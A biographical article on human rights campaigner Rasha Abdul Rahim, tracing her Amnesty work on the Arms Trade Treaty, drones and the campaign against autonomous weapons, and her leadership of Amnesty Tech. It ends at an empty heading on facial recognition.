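# Rasha Abdul Rahim: from arms-control research at Amnesty International to director of Amnesty Tech

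## Who is Rasha Abdul Rahim, and what did the arms-control work at Amnesty involve?

Rasha Abdul Rahim is a human rights campaigner and researcher who worked at Amnesty International's international secretariat in London, first on the arms trade and armed drones and later on technology. Abdul Rahim then directed Amnesty Tech, the organisation's global programme on technology and human rights, and later led People vs Big Tech, a network of civil-society groups that campaigns to limit the power of the largest technology companies. Some sources spell the surname Abdul-Rahim.

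Most of the dates below are when a job title first appears in a source, so the appointment may have come earlier.

| Post | Date | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigner on arms control, security trade and human rights, Amnesty International | April 2015 | First sighting; work at Amnesty began earlier |
| Researcher on the same subjects | April 2018 | First sighting |
| Researcher/adviser on AI and human rights, Amnesty International | 2018 | First sighting |
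| Deputy director, Amnesty Tech | 2019 | First sighting |
| Director, Amnesty Tech | April 2021 | First sighting; in post by then |
| Head of People vs Big Tech | August 2025 | End of the post |

Her job title switched back and forth between campaigner, adviser and researcher during the arms-control years, so the early rows may show changes in title more than promotions.

Abdul Rahim studied Modern and Medieval Languages at Cambridge as an undergraduate, then took a master's degree in International Relations and Diplomacy at SOAS, a University of London college that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. GISWatch's *Rasha Abdul-Rahim*, an author page for a yearly publication on digital rights, also lists a Graduate Diploma in Law. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, an undated profile on the site of a network of arms-trade specialists, describes Abdul Rahim as a deputy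 director still training to be a lawyer. In an undated interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, Abdul Rahim attributes entering the field partly to luck. A job at Amnesty came up during the master's degree, and Abdul Rahim worked in many different teams there before moving to arms control.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in December 2014, sets rules for international transfers of conventional arms. Wood and Abdul-Rahim (2015), in *The Birth and the Heart of the Arms Trade Treaty*, trace the idea to late 1993, when four arms-control advocates met in Amnesty's London offices and drafted a legally binding code of conduct, initially for European Union states. Ten years later Amnesty, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms launched the Control Arms campaign. In December 2006 the UN General Assembly voted 153 to 1 to begin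 consultations, with the United States opposed. A month of negotiations in July 2012 ended without agreement. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, the conference president took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

Amnesty's main aim in the last two years was to protect what it called the Golden Rule, which required states to assess, case by case, whether a transfer posed a substantial risk of contributing to serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The rule was already in the official draft of 2011, but the United States, China and Russia opposed it. Staff lobbied in capitals and at the UN, tracked how delegations voted, advised governments on legal wording and published research on the effects of arms transfers in countries such as Sudan and Côte d'Ivoire. Carolyn Norris, an independent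 consultant, evaluated this work for Amnesty International (2014), mainly by interviewing diplomats, activists and Amnesty staff. Most interviewees thought the lobbying and the legal advice had mattered most, and the advice got Amnesty staff into closed meetings where delegates settled the wording. They rated new research and mass mobilisation lower because by then they already accepted the case for a treaty, though Norris added that years of such campaigning had helped persuade them. Amnesty commissioned the study and employed some of the interviewees, so the praise should be treated with some caution, while the less flattering finding about research is probably more reliable.

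Abdul Rahim's own part in this is harder to establish. The Forum on the Arms Trade describes Abdul Rahim as "centrally involved" in the global campaign, and the interview lists the treaty among the subjects of Abdul Rahim's arms-control work, but neither describes a particular task. Norris identifies the key Amnesty staff by role, such as the head of the arms-control team and the legal adviser. According to GISWatch, Abdul Rahim was at some point in the Military, Security and Police Team, and a team of almost the same name ran much of the treaty work. The clearest evidence is the article Abdul Rahim wrote with Brian Wood, who led Amnesty's treaty campaign.

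That article explains what an exporting state must do under Article 6 of the treaty. The state must refuse any transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows, when it decides, that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Wood and Abdul-Rahim read "knows" broadly, so that a government that had reasonable suspicions and failed to follow them up would also be in breach.

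If Article 6 does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires a risk assessment. Officials ask whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. They also ask whether the recipient could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or offences under treaties on terrorism and organised crime. They must consider the risk of serious gender-based violence, a requirement new to arms-control treaties. They then consider measures that might reduce the danger, and must refuse the licence if an "overriding risk" remains.

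The dispute is over the word "overriding". Amnesty and its partners had wanted "substantial risk", meaning more likely than not. States including the United States, Russia, China and India opposed this, and the July 2012 conference ended with the vaguer term in the draft. Campaigners feared that exporters would use it to keep selling despite significant risks. Wood and Abdul-Rahim acknowledge that international law does not define "overriding" well, and favour a strict reading, under which a reasonable and credible risk of any of the listed harms should outweigh whatever the sale might do for peace and security. This would set the threshold for refusing a sale at least as low as "substantial risk" would have, and exporters have an obvious motive to resist it. The article is good evidence of Abdul Rahim's position, but it draws extensively on a guide that Clare da Silva wrote for Amnesty and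 on a book that da Silva and Wood edited, so it is weaker evidence of who worked out the legal argument.

In August 2016, Abdul Rahim and Rasha Mohamed, Amnesty's Yemen researcher, applied the treaty to the war in Yemen in *Yemen's horror exposes the deadly hypocrisy of arms exporters*. An airstrike on Abs Rural Hospital had recently killed ten people, and Amnesty had found bomb remnants at the site that appeared to be American- or British-made. Mohamed and Abdul Rahim argued that attacks on civilians by the Saudi-led coalition were so well documented that exporters could not claim not to know about them. They concluded that Britain, as a party to the treaty, and the United States, as a signatory, should authorise no arms for the coalition to use in Yemen. They also urged exporters to withhold approval until the importing state had given a legally binding guarantee on how it would use the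 weapons. In the 2015 article, such assurances had been only one possible way to reduce risk. An ambassador at the treaty conference in Geneva told Amnesty to "exercise patience" with an agreement only two years old.

The treaty grew from 78 states parties in late 2015 to 115 by August 2024, according to The Journal (2024), an Irish news site. Amnesty was still accusing "numerous governments" of flouting the rules.

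### Armed drones and European help for US strikes

Export rules do not cover every way one state can assist another's attacks. A government may lend a base or pass on telephone data without selling anything. Amnesty International's *Key Principles on the Use and Transfer of Armed Drones* (2017), published that October, sets out eight principles that address both exports and these other forms of assistance. The Forum on the Arms Trade lists Abdul Rahim as a contributor. In the launch statement, Amnesty International's *UN* (2017), Abdul Rahim said that drone use had made it possible to treat the whole world as a battlefield, with little oversight of unlawful killings.

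Amnesty does not oppose armed drones as such. Its principles start from the rule that, outside an armed conflict, a state may kill deliberately only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and must be able to show for each strike that capture was not possible. In war, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Amnesty International argued that "signature strikes", in which operators attack people whose identity they do not know because their behaviour fits a suspicious pattern, may deny people that presumption. The other principles call for:

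- public figures on strikes and casualties, with the legal basis for each strike;
- independent oversight, investigations, and remedies for victims;
- controls on help to other states' drone operations;
- a "presumption of denial" on transfers;
- regional and international standards, with civil society taking part in the drafting.

Article 7 of the treaty lets an exporter sell unless it finds an overriding risk. The principles reverse this with a presumption of denial, under which the exporter may sell only once it can reasonably show that the buyer will not commit or facilitate serious violations. Campaigners had seen a similar presumption dropped during the treaty negotiations.

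Six months later, Amnesty International's *Deadly Assistance* (2018) examined the principle on assistance in a full study covering the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy. Amnesty published it under its own name, but the Forum on the Arms Trade lists it among Abdul Rahim's publications, this time without the word "contributor". The research was mostly desk work on parliamentary papers, court reports, journalism and the intelligence files that Edward Snowden, a former worker at the US National Security Agency, leaked from 2013 onwards.

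In Britain, the study dealt mainly with bases that US forces use. According to leaked documents, a surveillance system at RAF Menwith Hill in Yorkshire, codenamed OVERHEAD, helped bring about a strike in Yemen in March 2012. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted five people killed, including a 60-year-old civilian walking nearby, and at least six civilians injured, six of them children. RAF Croughton in Northamptonshire has a direct communications link to the base in Djibouti from which US forces launch most strikes on Yemen and Somalia. British pilots had also served in a US drone unit in Nevada, though their role remained unclear.

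The German case concerned Ramstein Air Base. A device under a drone imitates part of a mobile-phone network, so a target's phone connects to it without the owner's knowledge. The phone's location then travels by satellite to Ramstein and by cable to ground stations in the United States. The Dutch government admitted giving Washington 1.8 million records of telephone metadata (details such as the time and place of a call), and press reports linked Dutch data to US targeting in Somalia. In January 2016, Italy agreed to let US forces launch armed drones from Sigonella in Sicily, initially for "defensive" strikes to protect special forces fighting Islamic State in Libya. The evidence is uneven because Dutch ministers had confirmed the data transfer and Italian ministers had spoken publicly about Sigonella, while the findings on Britain and Germany rest more heavily on leaks and journalism.

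Amnesty's legal argument starts from Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A state shares responsibility for another's unlawful act if it assists the act, knows the circumstances, and would itself have broken the law by doing the same thing. Knowledge is the difficult element, and Amnesty argued that near certainty is enough, as is wilful blindness to credible, readily available evidence. The help must contribute significantly but need not be essential, and the assisting state need not want the unlawful result. Amnesty also argued from human rights treaties, under which a state may be liable if it *should* have known. Years of published reports on unlawful US strikes would then count against any government that kept helping without safeguards.

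Even on this broad reading, Amnesty wrote in the Italian chapter that because of secrecy it could not conclude definitively that Italy was responsible, only that Italy was at risk of being responsible. Limiting strikes to "defensive" ones did not remove the risk, in Amnesty's view, because the United States defined self-defence too broadly.

Because of that gap in the evidence, Amnesty asked the four governments to stop any help that might contribute to unlawful strikes and to hold public inquiries with the power to compel witnesses. It also wanted binding rules requiring a risk assessment before any assistance and automatic suspension after credible reports of violations. It asked the United States to publish the rules on lethal force and investigate suspected unlawful killings.

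Two governments had replied by the time the study came out, according to Amnesty International's *Trump threat puts European role in lethal US drone strikes* (2018). The Netherlands denied cooperating with unlawful targeted killings and pointed to new safeguards on intelligence sharing, but confirmed that it had no specific policy on assisting US lethal operations. Germany said it could discuss intelligence matters only with parliamentary committees that meet in secret, and cited pending litigation. Britain and Italy had not replied. Abdul Rahim, whom Amnesty now called a researcher, said that governments confident that they had played no part in unlawful killings should be able to show it.

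Abdul Rahim was due to give a presentation to British parliamentarians on 23 April 2018, according to Amnesty International UK's *call for 'full public inquiry' into UK's secret involvement in US attacks*. On 25 April, 19 organisations repeated the central demand in a joint statement, Amnesty International's *European Assistance to the US Lethal Drone Programme* (2018). In *Stealth Bombing*, Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, called the study the fullest account to date of Europe's hidden role.

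A parliamentary inquiry reached similar conclusions in July. *UK 'complicit in killing civilians and risks being prosecuted'* (Dearden, 2018) reported the inquiry's finding that Britain was giving material assistance to a state that appeared to be violating international law. *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones, 2018) recommended published guidance on intelligence for allied strikes, and proposed that ministers judge ad hoc air cooperation with allies against criteria like those for arms exports. The group began its inquiry in 2016, well before Amnesty's study, so their agreement does not show that one influenced the other.

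### Weapons for policing

Law-enforcement weapons were another gap in the Arms Trade Treaty. Wood and Abdul-Rahim suggested that states bring them into its scope when amendments became possible in 2020. Abdul Rahim had already raised the issue of newer police equipment in Geneva in April 2015, in Amnesty International's statement *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*. Companies in the United States, Britain, Jordan, Israel, Spain and elsewhere were developing "less lethal" robotic weapons, including drones and ground vehicles that could apparently fire electric-shock darts or tear gas. Amnesty warned that these could still kill or seriously injure people. It cited the ShadowHawk, a surveillance drone from the US company Vanguard Defense Industries that could also carry weapons.

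A person operated most of these devices from a distance, and others fired automatically when someone touched them. They were not yet autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots" and want meaningful human control instead, under which a person must make the real decision about whom or what a weapon attacks. States discuss the question in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty on inhumane weapons. Abdul Rahim was attending the second round of these talks when Amnesty issued the 2015 statement.

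## What part did Abdul Rahim play in the campaign to ban autonomous weapons?

Abdul Rahim represented Amnesty in Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Abdul Rahim was attending UN talks for Amnesty by April 2015, sat on the coalition's steering committee by October 2018, and published a signed chapter on the subject in November 2019. Abdul Rahim argued most consistently that police forces as well as armies would end up using these weapons.

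### The coalition and Amnesty's place in it

Seven organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it publicly in London the following April. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became its coordinator, and her organisation kept that role until 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*. At the Geneva talks in August 2018, Wareham said the campaign had 76 member organisations in 32 countries (Wareham, 2018, *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). It now has more than 300.

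Amnesty was an early member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but not, strictly speaking, a founder. The campaign calls Amnesty a co-founder, and Amnesty describes itself as a founding member in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). But Abdul Rahim says in the Future of Life Institute interview that Amnesty joined in 2013. The launch announcement, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), supports her account. The steering committee then had nine member organisations, including all seven founders, and Amnesty was not among them. By 15 November 2013, Amnesty was among the British members listed in Article 36's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots*.

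The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was a coalition and in 2018 was not a registered legal entity. Its *Terms of Reference* (2018) made the steering committee responsible for setting strategy and policy, approving the budget and anything published in the coalition's name, overseeing the staff and deciding which organisations could join. Committee members aimed for consensus and otherwise voted by simple majority. When they decided by email, silence counted as agreement. They met in person about twice a year and by teleconference every six weeks. The coalition did not pay them, and an organisation that missed more than three meetings in a row might have to give up its seat. Companies and government representatives could endorse a ban but could not join the coalition.

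Eleven organisations sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2018. Ten of them had two named representatives each, while Amnesty had only Abdul Rahim. The other representatives included Bonnie Docherty and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, Richard Moyes of Article 36, the roboticist Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Amnesty divided its work on autonomous weapons between the arms-control team and Amnesty Tech, according to the campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018). GISWatch describes Abdul Rahim as leading this work. The seat gave Abdul Rahim a vote on the coalition's policy, but the committee acted collectively, so it is difficult to trace any decision to one member.

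### The 2015 talks and the policing argument

Abdul Rahim was the only Amnesty delegate on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015) for the second round of CCW talks, held in Geneva that April. Wareham led the delegation, which also included Docherty, Goose, Moyes, Sharkey and Williams. Wareham (2015) reports in *Report on Activities* that 90 countries took part and that Amnesty, in the session on international law, asked states to consider human rights law and policing. She does not name the speaker. It was probably Abdul Rahim, although another Amnesty delegate may have joined late, since the delegation grew from about 40 people on the March list to 50 at the meeting.

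In Amnesty International's statement from Geneva, Abdul Rahim said governments were starting to take the military questions seriously but still overlooking police use. Amnesty's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), an unsigned briefing launched at the talks, makes the case in detail.

Part of the problem was the forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It applies to civil wars as well as wars between states, but its first article excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Even a complete ban under the CCW might therefore leave police forces free to use the same weapons. Amnesty wanted the UN Human Rights Council to keep working on the subject, and proposed an informal working group on human rights within the CCW.

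The rules on force also differ. Soldiers at war may attack enemy combatants directly, but the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, require police officers to try non-violent means first. If those fail, officers must use no more force than they need and choose the option likely to do the least harm. They may fire a gun at someone only in a few situations, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means would not work. Deliberate killing is subject to the stricter limit in Amnesty's drone principles. Afterwards, officers must get medical help to the injured, and independent authorities must be able to review what happened.

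Besides recognising a target, a machine doing this work would have to judge how imminent a threat was, who posed it and whether talking might end it. Amnesty thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would write software capable of this in the foreseeable future. The briefing also said that a person facing a fully autonomous robot could not negotiate with it or signal an intention to surrender, so a confrontation that an officer might have calmed could end in a death.

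For evidence that police versions were coming, Amnesty collected examples of products already on the market:

- RiotBot, from the Spanish company TechnoRobot, was a ground robot for riot control and prisons. The company's website showed it with launchers for pepper projectiles.
- Guardium, an Israeli ground vehicle, could patrol a border on a programmed route and react to unexpected events by itself. It could also carry remotely operated weapons.
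- The AB2K, made in the United States, sprayed chemical irritants. It could be fitted to a drone, and its operator could be up to four miles away.
- The ShadowHawk drone had reportedly gone to a sheriff's office in Texas, with the ability to fire electric-shock projectiles from the air. The manufacturer's website said that the armed versions were not available to police.

Most of this came from company websites and arms-fair brochures, so it shows what manufacturers hoped to sell more than what police had bought. Amnesty acknowledged that people still controlled targeting and firing. It described the ShadowHawk as having a "fully autonomous function", but this referred to the avionics, not to choosing whom to shoot. The products are much better evidence that companies wanted to sell armed robots to police than that full autonomy was "only a matter of time", as Amnesty predicted.

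Others had made the policing argument before Abdul Rahim and Amnesty. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, warned the Human Rights Council in 2013 that governments might turn autonomous weapons on their own populations, and Human Rights Watch published a study of the human rights questions in 2014. Amnesty credited both. Heyns also spoke at the April 2015 talks, where he asked whether the word "lethal" belonged in the name of the weapons under discussion. Amnesty added a close comparison with policing standards and the evidence about products. The neglect of policing that it identified has continued. Human Rights Watch has since observed that states still approach the subject mainly through the laws of war, because they meet at the CCW. Privacy International (2026) also found that debate often focuses too narrowly on armed conflict.

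### The 2018 talks

On 12 April 2018, during another round of talks, Abdul Rahim moderated a coalition event on human control. The speakers were Docherty, Sharkey and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), Sharkey described different levels of human supervision. At the highest level, a person helps select the target. Below that, the software either offers several targets for the person to choose from or selects one that the person must approve. At a lower level still, the attack goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a short time.

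Sharkey argued that every level of human control below the top has a psychological weakness. People shown a list tend to assume one of the options must be right, and people asked to approve a choice do not look for evidence against it. A treaty that only required a person somewhere in the process could therefore allow weapons that nobody really controlled.

The next round opened on 27 August. In an Amnesty International statement that day, Abdul Rahim called on states to agree an "ambitious mandate" to address the risks. Twenty-six states, including Austria, Brazil and Egypt, had supported a total ban in April, while China wanted a new protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons. France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States opposed binding prohibitions, and Amnesty said all six were already developing autonomous weapons.

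Abdul Rahim again raised policing, this time citing Israel's recent use of semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza. This was better evidence than a brochure because the drones had actually been used against a crowd, although semi-autonomous drones were not the weapons the coalition wanted to ban. States had not opened treaty negotiations by the time Abdul Rahim's chapter appeared the following year.

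### "The weaponisation of AI"

The chapter, published in the 2019 edition of Global Information Society Watch, is the fullest version of the argument under Abdul Rahim's own name. Some passages match the 2015 briefing almost word for word. This suggests that Abdul Rahim helped to write the briefing but does not prove it, because organisations often reuse their own text.

Abdul Rahim treats autonomy as a matter of degree and holds that weapons must remain under meaningful human control, a term that the group Article 36 coined. In her view, pressing a button to attack a target that a machine has independently identified is not meaningful human control.

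The chapter then discusses the rights at stake, beginning with the right to life. In war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and not cause disproportionate harm to civilians. Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons could not do this in crowded, changing surroundings, because doing so requires understanding what people intend. Abdul Rahim also doubts that software could meet the policing standards set out in the 2015 briefing.

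Autonomous weapons could also threaten other rights. A government could use them against demonstrators without relying on people who might refuse the order. Training the targeting software would take large amounts of personal data, which could encourage mass surveillance, and historical bias in the data could determine whom the weapons attacked. Abdul Rahim cites a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's facial recognition tool wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about 39 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress. The test showed that a recognition system can make more mistakes about some groups than others, though it did not involve a weapon.

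The points about data were new since 2015. Abdul Rahim, then acting co-director of Amnesty Tech, expanded on them in a short post for the Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital Rights are Human Rights* (2020). Journalists had found that the US military was buying location data from ordinary apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Abdul Rahim suggested that such data might also help to develop autonomous weapons. The reporting did not establish this, and the military had bought the data to support special forces missions.

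Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons could not comply with existing law and that victims would have no remedy after a breach. A machine cannot be put on trial, and programmers, manufacturers and commanders could not reasonably foresee how it would behave in every situation. A commander without meaningful control also could not stop it from acting unlawfully. Abdul Rahim also warns of dangers to international security. Opponents could hack or deceive the weapons, autonomous systems could interact unpredictably, rival powers could start an arms race, and armed groups might obtain the software.

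Abdul Rahim proposes a binding treaty that prohibits the development, production, transfer and use of autonomous weapons and so keeps meaningful human control over force. France and Germany had suggested a non-binding political declaration as a first step. Abdul Rahim considered this far too weak, and compared it with the ethical principles that had failed to hold technology companies to account.

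By August 2019, 29 states supported a ban, and nearly 250 technology companies had pledged not to take part in making the weapons. In September 2018, 82 per cent of the European Parliament had also voted for a ban. But Abdul Rahim named seven states that were blocking negotiations, all of them known to be developing such weapons. One was Britain, which said it had no intention of making fully autonomous weapons. Abdul Rahim called this disingenuous because Britain defined them as machines able to understand "higher-level intent". Few weapons would meet that test, so a treaty with a definition like that would prohibit very little.

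### Could machines obey the law better than people?

The hardest objection for the campaign is that a machine does not panic or take revenge, so it might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. Wareham recorded several versions of this objection in 2015. Israel said careful use of autonomous weapons might even promote compliance with the laws of war. The United States thought they might help deter human rights violations, and Canada asked about the dignity of the people whose lives the weapons could save. Greece was uncomfortable with letting machines decide who dies, but asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if the weapons could comply fully with the law.

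In the chapter, Abdul Rahim calls this objection a false dichotomy. She argues that neither people nor machines are infallible, because algorithms reproduce human biases, and that human emotion can also lead to mercy. Her reply is incomplete, because the objection is about which of the two would make fewer mistakes. Campaigners also take a risk when they rely on what machines cannot do. At the April 2018 event, Scharre pointed out that experts in 2014 had not expected machines to be good at recognising objects and targets, and that four years later this was possible.

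Abdul Rahim gives a better answer elsewhere in the chapter, which is to combine the speed and data processing of machines with the legal and moral judgement of people, who would also act as a fail-safe. This could keep much of the promised accuracy without handing the decision to machines. Sharkey's account of supervision shows how difficult this would be in practice, because a person who has seconds to veto an attack can contribute little judgement.

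The arguments about accountability and dignity depend less on how well the machines perform. On accountability, a court might still hold a commander responsible for choosing to deploy an unpredictable weapon. Human control makes it possible to identify someone responsible, but it does not make governments investigate. Amnesty complained in the 2015 briefing that the United States had not properly investigated unlawful drone killings in Pakistan, even though people had controlled every strike. The dignity argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it would decide correctly. Improvements in the technology do not weaken this argument, but it will not persuade someone who mainly wants to reduce the number of deaths.

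Some governments also argued that existing law was enough. Canada considered international law broad enough to cover the weapons, and Britain was not convinced that new rules would add anything. They and others pointed to Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Amnesty International replied that few states had formal review procedures, that standards varied and that governments often kept the results private. At the 2015 talks, Human Rights Watch added that military lawyers had also called the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers unnecessary.

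The claim that existing law is enough looks weakest in policing. The reviews cover weapons for use in war, and a weapon can be lawful in one setting but not the other. Police may sometimes use tear gas, for example, but soldiers may not use it in armed conflict. If states would not agree to a ban, Amnesty wanted a moratorium, independent testing, and a rule that any state seeking to deploy such a weapon must first show that each specific use would be lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee came close to that last position in 2018, when it said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or peace, until someone had established that their use would respect the right to life.

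### The treaty effort in 2026

Stop Killer Robots has not yet secured a treaty. In February 2023, with the CCW talks stalled, more than 30 countries called for binding rules and agreed to work in other forums too. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December, with 152 states in favour, and a second resolution a year later led to consultations in New York in May 2025, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Killer Robots*. Campaigners now advocate a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for an agreement by 2026, which CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* describes as a crucial deadline for concluding negotiations. In August 2026, *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) was still urging states to conclude a treaty, ahead of that year's CCW review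 conference. Review conferences can open formal negotiations on a new protocol, as the coalition had hoped the 2016 conference would.

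## What did Abdul Rahim do at Amnesty Tech, and what came of it?

At Amnesty Tech, Abdul Rahim first ran the work on artificial intelligence and big data as deputy director, then led the whole programme until at least June 2023. In those years Amnesty Tech argued that the advertising business of Google and Facebook was incompatible with human rights, and campaigned for bans on facial recognition and invasive spyware. The outcome of this work is easiest to judge from the European Union's AI Act, which bans some of the practices that Abdul Rahim objected to in 2021 but still lets police use facial recognition under certain conditions.

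### How Amnesty Tech began

Amnesty Tech grew out of work that others had started while Abdul Rahim was still in arms control. *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, Baker's case study for the non-profit The Engine Room, traces the idea to the Arab Spring of 2011 and 2012, when protesters used social media to spread their message. In 2012 Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as project officer for technology and human rights, its first post of this kind. The first project was Panic Button, an app that let activists in danger alert trusted contacts from their phones. It produced false alarms and Amnesty eventually retired it, but it gave O'Carroll a chance to present the subject to senior leaders. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 helped convince them that surveillance was a human rights issue and that Amnesty needed a team for it.

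O'Carroll made the case for that team with Sherif Elsayed-Ali, whom Baker calls a co-founder, and Danna Ingleton, who worked on protecting human rights defenders. They promised not to ask for new money from Amnesty's central budget. It still took them about 18 months to secure a full post for O'Carroll and half of Elsayed-Ali's time as manager. Amnesty's German section paid for three early positions, including a hacker in Berlin, and the Ford Foundation helped shape and fund the plan.

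A larger research programme followed in 2018. By mid-2020, Amnesty Tech had 15 people in seven countries, working in three teams. One worked on surveillance, the Security Lab investigated digital attacks on activists and journalists, and the third covered AI and big data. When staff found a flaw in Qatar's contact-tracing app that exposed the data of millions of people, the authorities fixed it within 24 hours. But Amnesty lost a court case in Israel that sought to revoke the export licence of NSO Group, the company behind the Pegasus spyware. Amnesty supported Baker's study, which relied mostly on interviews with founders and staff, so the study is more reliable on how the programme developed than on how much it achieved.

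### From deputy director to director

As deputy director, Abdul Rahim headed the AI and Big Data team, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade, and kept responsibility for Amnesty's work on autonomous weapons. The team examined how governments and companies designed and used new technologies, and challenged the business model of the largest technology companies.

It is less clear when Abdul Rahim was promoted to director. Amnesty called Abdul Rahim the director of Amnesty Tech in April 2021, yet Baker's case study, which The Engine Room released in November 2022, describes O'Carroll as "now director". The study was already old when it came out. Guzman's announcement of the study, *Weaving tech into human rights work*, dates the interviews to 2020 and acknowledges the delay. Abdul Rahim's 2020 post for the Digital Freedom Fund listed the title of acting co-director, so the handover was probably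 under way by then. O'Carroll therefore seems to have left the role between the summer of 2020 and April 2021. *Tanya O'Carroll, Senior Fellow*, a profile by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, says that O'Carroll went on to coordinate People vs Big Tech, the network that Abdul Rahim later led.

### The case against Google and Facebook

Amnesty International's *Surveillance Giants*, published in November 2019, sets out the programme's main argument about large technology companies. It concerns what Amnesty calls the surveillance-based business model, earning advertising money by collecting and profiling users' data on a mass scale.

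The argument begins with how Google and Facebook make money. Both offer useful services without charging a fee, and collect data about the people who use them. Their software analyses the data to profile people in detail and predict their interests and behaviour. The companies then sell advertisers the chance to reach a chosen group, but do not sell the personal data itself. Advertising brought in 84 per cent of Google's revenue and 98 per cent of Facebook's. Because better predictions attract more advertisers, each company has a reason to collect more data about more people, including from phones, household devices and other companies' websites.

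Amnesty then argued that people could not realistically refuse this surveillance. Google handled about 90 per cent of internet searches, and more than 2.5 billion active devices ran its Android system. Facebook's main platform had 2.45 billion monthly users, and the company also owned WhatsApp and Instagram. If people need these services to find information, speak and organise, they have to accept surveillance to exercise their other rights. Amnesty concluded that consent on those terms was not freely given, and that intrusion on this scale could never be necessary or proportionate.

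The harm to privacy leads to other harms. Profiles can reveal or imply a person's ethnicity, political opinions or vulnerabilities, and advertisers can use these profiles to exclude or manipulate people. Amnesty's best-known example was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data from 87 million Facebook profiles to target voters. Amnesty saw this as a product of the ordinary business model, which depends on gathering such data and using it to influence people.

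The last step in the argument is that data and advertising income strengthen the companies' hold on the market, which makes it harder for users to leave and for regulators to act. Governments also want access to the data, so they have less reason to stop companies collecting it. Amnesty called on states to enforce existing law, reduce or eliminate mass private surveillance and consider structural reforms. It told the companies to move to a different business model.

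Facebook rejected the description in a letter that Amnesty printed with the report. Steve Satterfield, its director of privacy and public policy, made these main points:

- People choose to join Facebook, so its use of data is not comparable to involuntary surveillance by a government.
- Facebook sells advertisements, and uses data to make them relevant. The income pays for a free service through which people can exercise freedom of expression and association.
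- It requires only a name, age, gender and contact details at sign-up, and does not infer sexual orientation or personality traits.
- It may receive data about people without accounts, but does not build profiles of them.
- Its News Feed aims to show people interesting and relevant posts, and not to maximise the time they spend on the site.
- It was restricting the targeting of housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States to prevent discrimination.

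Google's senior staff discussed the findings with Amnesty and sent information about the company's policies.

Some of Facebook's corrections were narrower than they looked. Amnesty pointed out that asking for four details at sign-up does not limit what the company collects afterwards. Facebook said that Free Basics, its free internet service for poorer countries, did not store what people did on other companies' services, but its privacy policy showed that it stored which services they visited, together with their phone numbers, for 90 days.

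The main disagreement is about whether people can choose to avoid the two companies. Amnesty's market figures show that few people avoid both, but not that nobody could give up Facebook. Facebook's tracking of people without accounts is stronger evidence that choice is limited. In 2018, its Like button appeared on 8.4 million websites and sent information to the company when someone visited them. The argument that membership is voluntary does not apply to visitors who had never joined Facebook, because they had not agreed to its terms. Facebook said it built no profiles of non-users, which would make the intrusion less serious, but outsiders had little means of checking this.

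Abdul Rahim's documented connection to *Surveillance Giants* is through the AI and Big Data team, which Abdul Rahim headed and which focused on challenging this business model, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade. But Amnesty published the report under its own name, and the Forum's list of Abdul Rahim's publications omits it, although it includes the chapter on autonomous weapons from the same month. Foxglove credits O'Carroll with leading the work on the business model. Abdul Rahim may have commissioned, edited or helped to write the report, but there is no good evidence of this.

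Amnesty Tech continued to make this argument after Abdul Rahim became director. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the US Congress that the company had put profit before safety. Al Ghussain (2021), in *Facebook Files*, responded for Amnesty Tech by calling for a ban on surveillance advertising, a more specific demand than the 2019 report's call to reduce private surveillance.

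### Facial recognition and the EU's AI Act

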